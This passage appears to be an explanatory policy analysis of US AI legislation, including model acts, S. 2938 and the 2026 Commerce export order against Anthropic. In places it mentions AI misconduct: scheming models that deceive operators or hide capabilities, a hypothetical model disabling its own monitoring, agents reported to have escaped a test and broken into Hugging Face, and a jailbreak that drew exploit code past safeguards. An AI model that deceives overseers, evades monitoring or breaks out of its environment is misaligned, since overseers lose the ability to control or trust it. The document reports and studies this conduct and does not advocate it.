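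A company whose application was refused could appeal to a permanent board, which could consider it afresh, and then to the courts. Zvi thought this had the priorities backwards. Criminal appeals protect innocent people from punishment, he argued, but the act's main purpose is to prevent a dangerous release, and giving the company repeated chances makes a mistaken approval more likely. Jules Robins, another reader whose comments Zvi published, noted that the act partly addresses this by giving a second agency official legal standing to challenge the agency's head for being insufficiently cautious, though confidentiality rules could hinder that official.

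Under the act, training a system after the agency has refused a permit, or knowingly breaking the conditions of an approval, would be a felony carrying 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would be a misdemeanour carrying six months to a year. As Zvi observed, the lighter penalty gives companies a reason not to apply.

### Emergency powers

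The permit system deals with one application at a time. Section 16 of the act is for situations that can't wait. According to Zvi, the president may declare an emergency because of a national security risk related to AI. The emergency can last for up to a year, after which only Congress can extend it. While it lasts, the government could:

- suspend permits;
- stop activities related to frontier AI;
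- require particular safety precautions;
- seize model weights;
- limit access to hardware;
- impose a general moratorium.

A final clause allows any other action consistent with the act that the administrator "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk". As in the aviation statute, the wording relies on an official's opinion, so a court would have little to test. The clause also lets the administrator choose the measures, even though the president makes the declaration.

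These powers are broader than those in any of the Senate proposals because they could apply to a training run, a model in internal use or a product already on the market. But seizing the developer's weights would not affect copies that other people had already downloaded or stolen.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, described the enforcement provisions more harshly. His article, *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, appeared in the libertarian magazine *Reason* in 2024. Effective altruism is the philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Chilson wrote that after a presidential declaration the administrator could seize and even destroy hardware and software, post guards to remove people from buildings, and call on the FBI and federal marshals. Anyone who ignored an emergency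 order and failed to take steps within their power to comply would commit a felony.

Chilson also said that a separate power would let the administrator close the entire frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority", before any presidential declaration. The center replied within weeks. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe (2024) accused Chilson of inflating the period and wrote that the powers "would lapse after 2 months without presidential approval".

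Neither Chilson nor Green-Lowe quoted the clause, and Zvi's summary covers only the presidential declaration, so their exchange doesn't settle whether the limit was six months or two. Both figures could come from one provision, under which an order by the administrator could run for six months but ended after two unless the president approved it. Chilson would then have reported the maximum, and Green-Lowe the point at which the administrator needed the president's approval. Green-Lowe would be right on the main issue, since the administrator could not keep the industry closed for six months alone. If the act has no such two-month condition, his reply was wrong.

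The dispute is narrower than the tone of the two pieces suggests. Green-Lowe did not deny that an unelected official could act first and get the president's approval later. Even two months is a long time for an industry-wide order, since it is about half the length of the training run in the earlier example. Zvi describes the permit appeals in detail but mentions no procedure, like the one nuclear licensees have, for challenging an emergency order.

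General administrative law would probably have filled part of this gap. A company could have asked a federal court to review the administrator's order, although courts don't review a president's own decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. Compensation is less certain. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but courts have often refused compensation when officials destroyed property to deal with an immediate public danger. Neither Zvi nor Chilson reports a compensation clause in the 2024 text.

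Zvi disliked states of emergency and acknowledged that a government might invent one to escape ordinary law, but he still supported the section. He asked critics what they would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat to the country, given that Congress could not pass a law in time. He thought a president would act with or without a statute, and that it was better to authorise the power openly.

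That is a good argument for letting someone stop a particular dangerous system, but a weaker one for a moratorium on every frontier developer, because a threat from one company's model does not by itself justify stopping the others. An industry-wide halt might make sense if several models shared the same flaw, or if an escaped system were running on many companies' computers. The act could have required the president to find that narrower measures would fail before imposing a general moratorium.

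### Chilson's other objections

On social media, Chilson called the act "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation I've read in my entire policy career". In his article, he wrote that the agency would govern systems ranging "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe answered that the act explicitly exempts harmless systems such as weather models. In Zvi's reading, weather forecasting, search engines, self-driving cars and fraud detection are on a list of uses that would qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages. A small weather model would fall into the first tier and face no requirements, while a large one might have to file the short form, which is a minor burden but not quite an exemption.

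Zvi thought the fast-track list might be too generous. He argued that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose its developer declares. Robins similarly argued that a model built for a narrow commercial task, such as predicting supply and demand, might have to learn so much about the world that it became broadly capable.

Chilson and Green-Lowe disagreed more sharply about open-source models. Chilson wrote that their developers would have to verify and track every user and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, noting that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that the act told regulators to treat them fairly. However, a fee waiver doesn't help a developer that can't get a permit, and the deployment criteria include how the developer would trace the model's use, prevent dangerous modifications, keep it out of countries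 without adequate AI safety laws and shut it down if necessary. Nobody can do these things after publishing the weights. The act forbids automatic refusals and asks the judges to weigh the benefits of open development, so Chilson was wrong to describe a scoring criterion as an absolute duty, but in practice he was probably close to the truth for third-tier models. Zvi, who favours restricting such models, concluded that no reasonable set of safety criteria could allow high-concern weights to be published.

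Chilson's objections to the agency's independence were stronger, and Green-Lowe's short letter did not address them. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, major new regulations normally wait 60 days before taking effect, and Congress can cancel them by joint resolution. The model act would let the administrator skip the wait if delay would prevent the agency from containing a major security risk. Chilson described this as an attempt to exempt the agency from the 1996 law. The quoted clause is more limited, because Congress could still cancel a rule. Existing law also lets the president waive the wait in an emergency, so the clause would mainly give that decision to the administrator.

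When Congress cancels a rule, the agency normally may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form. The model act's next paragraph, which is harder to defend, would treat a new rule as different if it changed at least one important threshold or consequence by 20%. If Congress rejected a limit of 10^24 operations, the agency could try again with 1.2 × 10^24, or even with a stricter limit of 8 × 10^23. Zvi, who defended most of the act against Chilson, agreed with him here and wanted the paragraph removed.

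The act would also bar judges from weakening or setting aside a rule that made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, unless clear and convincing evidence showed that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the administrator had exceeded his or her authority. Courts usually strike down a regulation if the agency failed to give adequate reasons for it, but under this clause such a rule could survive unless the company proved that removing it would be safe. That may be impossible to prove about a new technology, so the clause would make the agency's mistakes hard to correct.

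Another passage responds to the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. The act declares that Congress intends to delegate decisions about the security risks of advanced AI, and it directs courts to interpret the agency's authority broadly. Any halt law that leaves important choices to an agency would benefit from clear language on this point.

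Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the permits an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need the government's permission before they could speak. Some American courts have treated computer code as protected speech, so this objection is strongest against permits to publish code or weights and weaker against permits to assemble large collections of chips. Zvi dismissed Duffield's comment as the sort of thing Cato always says and did not answer the argument.

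Zvi asked someone with experience in unrelated political causes to read the act before hearing his opinion. This person found it professionally drafted but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one could begin enforcement sooner. The Romney group's bill avoided this problem by using the Commerce Department. Robins worried that developers might learn to train frontier models on scattered ordinary computers, which would undermine a system built around tracking specialised hardware. The act's text also contains at least one error, a reference to emergency powers in Section 11, which by Zvi's account deals with appeals.

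### Private auditors in the 2025 act

The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced its Responsible AI Act on 29 April 2025. Green-Lowe described the new text as friendlier to Republicans because it relied less on bureaucracy and administrative law.

Under the 2025 act, independent auditors would examine a frontier model and certify that its safeguards were sufficient to prevent a catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand further safeguards, or block deployment if it found the audit inadequate. The auditors would do most of the technical work, but the government would still issue the permit. Under the 2024 act, government judges would have evaluated every application themselves, with outside technical help.

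Green-Lowe argued that compulsory audits would also make auditors more independent. In 2025 developers could choose whether to hire outside evaluators, and many gave them only a preview version of a model or too little time to test it. An evaluator who complained had no leverage because the company could release the model anyway. If the company needed a satisfactory audit to get its permit, it would have to provide proper access. But auditors may still depend on developers for their income, especially if each developer chooses and pays its own. The agency could counter this by rejecting inadequate audits, but only if it had enough expertise to recognise them, which is why the act includes special hiring rules. *The Frontier Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives, later revived the idea of licensed private assessors.

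The new act covers far fewer developers because it exempts those who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow systems with limited applications. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at the speed assumed earlier, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations, which is seven times the Senate threshold and about 700 times the 2024 act's second-tier threshold. The exemptions address most complaints about small companies and harmless software, but they also remove the early warning that the second tier's monthly tests would have provided. A company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model would not need a permit.

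The 2025 act also narrowed other duties. Chilson had complained that under the 2024 act a person who bought or sold even one covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. The 2025 act requires reports only from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. The 2024 act would also have made developers strictly liable for harm and allowed punitive damages. Under the 2025 act, groups of people can sue only if they have suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages, though the federal government can also sue on the public's behalf.

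Both the announcement and Green-Lowe's account of the later act describe permits only for deployment, whereas the 2024 act would have required separate permission to train a model and to keep its weights. If the later act dropped those requirements, as these descriptions suggest, only its emergency powers could stop a model that a company had trained and was using internally.

The center kept those powers. In its announcement, it promised "specific procedures for government intervention" and compensation for innocent parties, which would help a company that lost business because of a threat it had not caused. Green-Lowe called the powers "carefully limited" and said they would be triggered by an AI system that is causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. That sounds narrower than the 2024 act's trigger, a national security risk. These summaries show that the center added compensation,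 but they come from the act's supporters and omit the legal test, the maximum duration of an order and the official who must approve it, so they do not establish that the center narrowed the powers.

Green-Lowe meant the emergency powers for cases where a rogue AI or a reckless developer needed days or weeks to carry out a plan. Congress could pass an ordinary law to deal with slower harms, and faster ones would happen before any government could respond. He feared that without rules written in advance, officials would either hesitate because they didn't know what they were allowed to do, or overreact and nationalise the whole industry. Older export-control and emergency laws already gave the government some authority to intervene, though he claimed it had none.

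He also stressed that an order is of little use if officials don't know where to send it. In 2025, he wrote, the government had no list of the country's data centres and would need at least several months to hire experts and begin telling specific companies to stop. The act's chip reports and office of technical analysts would shorten that delay. Green-Lowe said the center wanted the government to be able to pause AI development quickly, but was not asking for a pause.

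He expected critics to say that any delay would help China. He answered that the act's security rules would make American technology harder to steal, and that a careful audit might take three extra weeks, too little to decide the race. The first point has some merit because Chinese developers could learn a great deal from stolen weights. The three-week figure is his own estimate and excludes the time a company would need to fix any problems the auditor found.

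### No sponsor and little money

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) described the second act as ambitious by the standards of Congress but roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. The center invited congressional offices to borrow any part of the act without requiring credit. No member of Congress was reported to have introduced either act. The first had no sponsor when Chilson wrote his article, and in 2025 Green-Lowe was still presenting the model legislation as a proof of concept that gave policymakers something definite to discuss.

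By his count, the center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years, with never more than ten staff. Three offices had accepted its suggested changes to their own bills, for example to strengthen a safety office's powers. He would not name the offices, so outsiders can't check how much the changes mattered, and none of those bills passed. The meetings also influenced how strict a policy the center was prepared to propose. He wrote that congressional staff tended to give "blank stares" and end the conversation when they heard about a ban or pause on superintelligence research, but invited the center back when it proposed compulsory audits. He thought even binding rules for American developers were at the limit of what Congress would consider.

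Green-Lowe published this account in 2025 as an appeal for donations. The center's usual donors had stopped supporting it, and he warned that it would have to shut down unless it found more money within 30 days. He later wrote that institutional funding had "unexpectedly" run out and that the center had turned to the public only as a last resort. Donors eventually told the center that they considered other organisations more cost-effective, but according to Green-Lowe, they couldn't or wouldn't explain how they had measured cost-effectiveness.

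## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 29 September 2025. Their 2023 framework had called for a licence. The new bill would instead have the Department of Energy test the largest models and advise Congress on permanent rules. A developer would have to take part in the testing to release its model, but could then release it whatever the tests found.

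The senators introduced the bill while President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach to AI, as FedScoop noted.

### Which models and developers

S. 2938 covers any AI system whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The Romney group's bill set the same threshold but also required the model to be general-purpose or specialised in a dangerous field. Hawley and Blumenthal added no such condition, so their bill would cover a weather model that exceeded the threshold.

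The secretary of energy could write a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president, so it is about as hard to enact as an amendment to the act itself. The bill includes no fast procedure for the vote. The main advantage over an ordinary amendment is that Congress would already have finished wording to vote on. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggested that the sponsors included the clause to keep the threshold up to date as algorithms improve.

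The duties apply to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. The Romney group's bill would have reached anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, but this bill covers modifications only if they are substantial, and it does not define "substantially". It has no exemption for small companies or universities.

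### The testing programme

The secretary of energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The Romney group had also named the Department of Energy as one of four candidates for the job. The new programme would have no money of its own, as Coyle (2025) pointed out in *Review*, a post on a chemical plant security blog, whereas the Romney group's bill authorised $50 million.

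Developers would have to give the department whatever it needed for the programme when it asked, including the model's code, training data and weights, the software through which people use it, and details of its design and training. With the weights, the department could run the model on its own computers, whereas the Romney group's office would have relied on the developer's test results.

The tests would estimate how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes:

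- loss of control;
- use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market;
- "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do;
- an attempt at any of these.

Some of the testing would be classified. Red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to get round the model's safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those the department expected in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange outside assessments and "blind model evaluations". The bill does not define that phrase, but it presumably means that assessors would not know whose model they were judging.

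After the tests, the developer would get a formal report on the risks and safety measures. Blumenthal said the legislation would give the public the information it needs to benefit from AI, according to Biometric Update. However, the bill requires only that report and a plan for Congress, so the department would not have to publish any results.

Loss of control, which MIRI had asked the Romney group to add in 2024, is the first risk on the list. It is defined broadly enough to include a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which would cover both a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in French and one that disables its own off switch. This breadth does little harm in a testing programme, where examiners can concentrate on the serious cases. But if the same definition triggered a halt power, an official could stop almost any language model.

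The department would also hold several companies' most valuable files. Coyle objected that the bill does not limit how the department may share them, either on its own initiative or in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. Existing law partly answers this objection, since that act exempts trade secrets and properly classified material, and a separate criminal statute punishes officials who disclose trade secrets without authority. Theft is a more serious worry, because a government store of several companies' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies and the bill sets no security standard for it.

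### What happens after a failed test

The bill prohibits anyone from deploying an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) requires them to participate in the programme and provide materials on request. Neither duty requires a system to pass a test, and the bill does not require an official to approve a release.

Suppose a company hands over its new model and the department's red team finds that the model regularly disables the software monitoring it. The department sends the company a report describing the problem and recommending safeguards, but the company can ignore the recommendations and put the model on sale. If a second company has built a much safer model but refuses to hand over the weights because it fears a leak, it is barred from releasing the model and faces a fine for every day it refuses.

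The bill leaves "participate" undefined, so the energy department could claim that a company participates only if it carries out the safeguards in its report. A court would probably reject that, because the bill calls the department's containment measures "recommended" and describes the programme's purpose as giving Congress data and insights for federal oversight. The department would also advise Congress on licensing requirements under the bill, which would make little sense if it could already withhold permission.

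The bill is less clear about whether a company must wait for the tests to finish. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described a duty to submit systems for testing before deployment. The bill directs the department to "offer" testing but sets no deadline. A company could release its model while the tests were still running if participation means enrolling and answering requests. But if participation means completing the tests, an understaffed department could hold up a release indefinitely without finding a danger. The Romney group's 90-day limit would have prevented such a delay.

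The sponsors could have made release depend on the evaluation's results, as a later House bill would. Under the American AI Security Act of November 2026, developers would generally have to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take 30 more, and the developer could release it if the government missed its deadline.

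### The fine

Anyone who violated the duty to take part or the bar on deployment would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, and the bill sets no maximum. It does not specify who would set the amount, whether the fine is civil or criminal, or how a company could contest it. A company would probably have to argue in court that it had participated, or that the department's requests went beyond what the programme needed.

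Biometric Update wrote that the fine was high enough to hurt even the largest companies and stop them from treating it as a cost of doing business. But at the minimum rate, a company that had spent $1 billion on training would have to pay fines for 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to match that amount, and a firm with a profitable model might accept that. Unlike the Romney group's bill, S. 2938 has no prison terms and does not let the attorney general seek a court order.

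### Models already in use or still in the laboratory

The bill has no separate rule for models already on the market. Its definition of deployment includes selling a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", and a company that hosts a model provides access every day. The most natural reading is therefore that the developer of an existing hosted model would have to join the programme or stop serving customers. If the developer had already published the weights, the bar on deployment would come too late to prevent their release, but the developer would still have to join the programme and hand over materials.

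The bill does not limit testing to new models, so the department could examine one that had been in use for a year. If it found a serious danger, it could warn the developer, recommend safeguards and inform Congress, but it could not order the company to withdraw or restrict the model. It also might not learn of problems that appeared after release, because S. 2938 does not require reports of harmful incidents. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update, has argued that testing before deployment "is not enough" and that Congress should also require such reports.

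MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a largely enthusiastic post by a member of its governance team, criticised the bill for not requiring disclosure before a company starts training a model or uses one internally. The bill does cover internal models to some extent, because the duty to take part isn't tied to release and starting a training run can make someone a covered developer. The department could therefore ask a company about a finished model that only its own staff used.

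It is doubtful whether the duty applies during training, because the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The department would also have to know about a model before asking for it, and developers have no duty to announce one. The Romney group's 2024 framework would have required notice before training. MIRI's criticism is therefore right in practice. Even with full information, the department could not stop a training run or internal use.

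### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months to test models and draw conclusions. The secretary would update the recommendation at least once a year while the programme ran. The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The deployment bar has no end date, but it would mean little once there was no programme to join.

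The plan would have to analyse the test results, including any evidence that models can copy themselves, scheme or automate AI research. It would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically. It would also recommend whether to create a new agency. If testing showed that a danger was imminent, the secretary would have to give Congress "clearly articulated options" for government action against it.

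The programme has a further planning duty for artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that has, or could easily gain, all of the following characteristics:

- it can work on its own for long periods towards broad goals;
- it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in most areas, a phrase that reappears in the summary of the Sanders–Casar ban;
- it could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

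If such a system "seems likely to arise", the department must propose ways to prevent or manage its development, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

Nationalisation drew more attention than the rest of the planning duty. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) wrongly warned that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it thought bad outcomes likely enough. The department could only propose nationalisation, and Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could act on it. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel industry because Congress had not authorised it, and a request for policy options would not authorise a seizure either. The clause shows how seriously the sponsors took the possibility of superintelligence, which is why the MIRI post welcomed it.

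### Information-gathering or regulation

Hawley presented the bill as a transparency measure. His press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), emphasised that developers would submit product information before deployment. MIRI similarly described the disclosures as a way to help the government act later. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* classifies the bill as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. That classification is odd, because the bill would fine companies at least $1 million a day.

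Coyle agreed that the bill gives the department no regulatory power over developers. But he called its combination of compulsory disclosure and heavy fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" and said it was certain to grow into active regulation. One of his reasons was that nothing in the text forbids the department to regulate. That reason is weak, because a federal agency can't regulate unless Congress authorizes it. The planning duty supports his prediction better. Within a year the department would have testing staff, confidential evidence and a legal duty to recommend rules, all of which would make a licensing law easier to pass.

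Biometric Update overstated the department's power when it described "pre-market approvals", because the department would not approve anything. The bill is still regulation, since companies would have to comply or pay penalties, but any company could meet its conditions by cooperating. That may have been the most the sponsors could hope for in 2025. This design also answers one objection to licensing, that an agency would have to judge models before anyone knew how to measure their dangers. However, if the department discovered an immediate danger in the programme's first month, it could only write a report.

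### Title VI of the Blackburn draft

In 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put the whole programme into a much larger draft bill, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. The initials of its full title spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. The spaces for the bill number and committee are still blank. The draft's 17 titles also cover children's online safety, copyright, chatbots, electricity prices and the legal immunity of internet platforms.

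Title VI repeats S. 2938 almost word for word, with the same compute threshold, duties, minimum fine, planning duty and seven-year limit. It doesn't make release depend on test results. Blackburn left out the opening section on the programme's purposes, one of the clearest signs that the sponsors of S. 2938 wanted the tests to inform Congress. She also replaced their definition of artificial intelligence with a similar one from a 2020 law. Neither change affects a company's duties.

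A general clause at the end of Blackburn's draft would make more difference. Under it, the draft would generally take effect 180 days after enactment, which would give the department time to set up the programme before companies had to take part. S. 2938 sets no starting date for its duties, so they would apply from the day of enactment, up to 90 days before developers had a programme to join. Read literally, the bill could forbid every release in that period, though a court would probably refuse to punish a company for not joining a programme that didn't exist.

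Under the liability rules in Title VII, a bad test result would have consequences that it does not have under S. 2938. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer for careless design or inadequate warnings, and a court could award damages or order the company to change its conduct. An unclassified federal report that had warned the developer of the danger would be valuable evidence that the developer knew the risk. But claimants would have to show harm, so these lawsuits could not replace a power to stop a dangerous release.

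Although the draft's title includes the aim of ending "regulatory interstate chaos", Title VI contains no clause displacing state AI laws. A separate section preserves generally applicable laws, such as negligence law. State laws written specifically for frontier models would therefore probably survive unless they conflicted with the federal programme. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, records that Blackburn also became a cosponsor of the original bill on 19 March 2026.

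### The demand for a vote

The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted federal rules mainly to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Nearly nine months later, on 22 June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the referral as the latest action.

The sponsors tried to revive the bill in September 2026, after swarms of AI agents had broken into public websites and employees of leading AI companies had warned about their own products. They asked for a vote in a letter to congressional leaders, which Solender (2026) reported on 15 September in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They wrote that the incidents had removed any doubt about the damage such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The bill would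 have had models tested for this kind of behaviour, but would not have let the department halt a model that showed it.

The timing was poor because House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the November elections. Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. By the end of the month, wider bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

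Hawley was already promoting another approach. On 30 September he called for a law that would make companies liable for harm caused by AI agents they had designed recklessly, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported. He had made a similar argument at the 2023 hearing. He also objected to AI executives helping to write their own industry's rules. By mid-November he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had a liability proposal called the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

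S. 2938 had no reported committee or floor vote by December 2026, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Blumenthal will be in the Senate majority and Hawley in the minority if the two senators reintroduce the bill.

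## The export-control order and the Hugging Face breach, summer 2026

While S. 2938 was still in committee, the Commerce Department forced two frontier models off the market without any new law. On 12 June 2026 it sent the AI company Anthropic a letter restricting foreigners' access to its newest models, and within hours Anthropic switched them off for everyone. A month later, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. By late July, members of Congress who had been debating how to test models were introducing bills that would let the government shut them down.

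### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released Fable to the public with safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

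Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it exported either model or released it to any "foreign person". The term covers anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, wherever they live, and so included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

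The restriction would last until the department revised or withdrew it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reported, and breaking it could bring criminal penalties. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

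*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' disagreement over how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, claimed that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

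Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But according to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is a better assessment than the order implied.

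On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos without a licence. This also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He kept the restrictions on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

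By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said this classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". He set no criteria for reimposing it and, as Spencer Fane noted, offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

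### Few ways to challenge the order

A nuclear operator facing an immediate suspension can demand a hearing and make the regulator's staff defend their evidence within days, but Anthropic had no comparable right. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on judicial review and public notice of new rules. The export regulations let companies appeal some decisions to the BIS under secretary, but an appeal does not automatically suspend the decision. Kessler, the under secretary, would also have been reviewing a letter signed by his superior.

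Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion is a California company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had lost access. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reported that Legion asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to set the directive aside. Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Courts sometimes hear such claims even when a statute rules out ordinary review. The department lifted the controls a week later, before any reported ruling, so there was little left for the judge to set aside.

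### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company privately, in what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. The department had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. It cut off a legal software team in Canada, although the regulation concerns military intelligence in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

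Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, examined what the government might be controlling. Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff. A model's answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

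The third possibility, that access to a running model is an export, has the weakest support. BIS published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote use, which suggests that many members thought BIS had none.

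The department's best reply is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answered by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Engineers can do this laboriously, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is sound, but the danger was real, since Anthropic had itself accused Chinese developers of distilling its models.

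Even if the department was right on every point, its power covers only exports. An American who asks Fable a question in the United States exports nothing. Domestic users lost the model only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, and a developer that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Training a model in the United States isn't an export either, so a developer could continue training and use the result internally if it kept foreign employees away from the model. That restriction would hurt a company that depends on foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein pointed out that it might exclude the people needed to fix the problem. But export controls would still be an indirect and unreliable way to stop a training run. The regulations also generally exempt published software, so they would do little once a developer had released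 its weights publicly.

### The other emergency statutes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. In some respects it reaches further than export law. For example, the Treasury has used it to bar certain cloud services to Russia. However, Congress amended the act to protect trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, and a court might decide that a model's answers count as such. The act also requires a foreign interest, so the president usually could not use it against an American company that trains a model in Texas and serves it to American customers.

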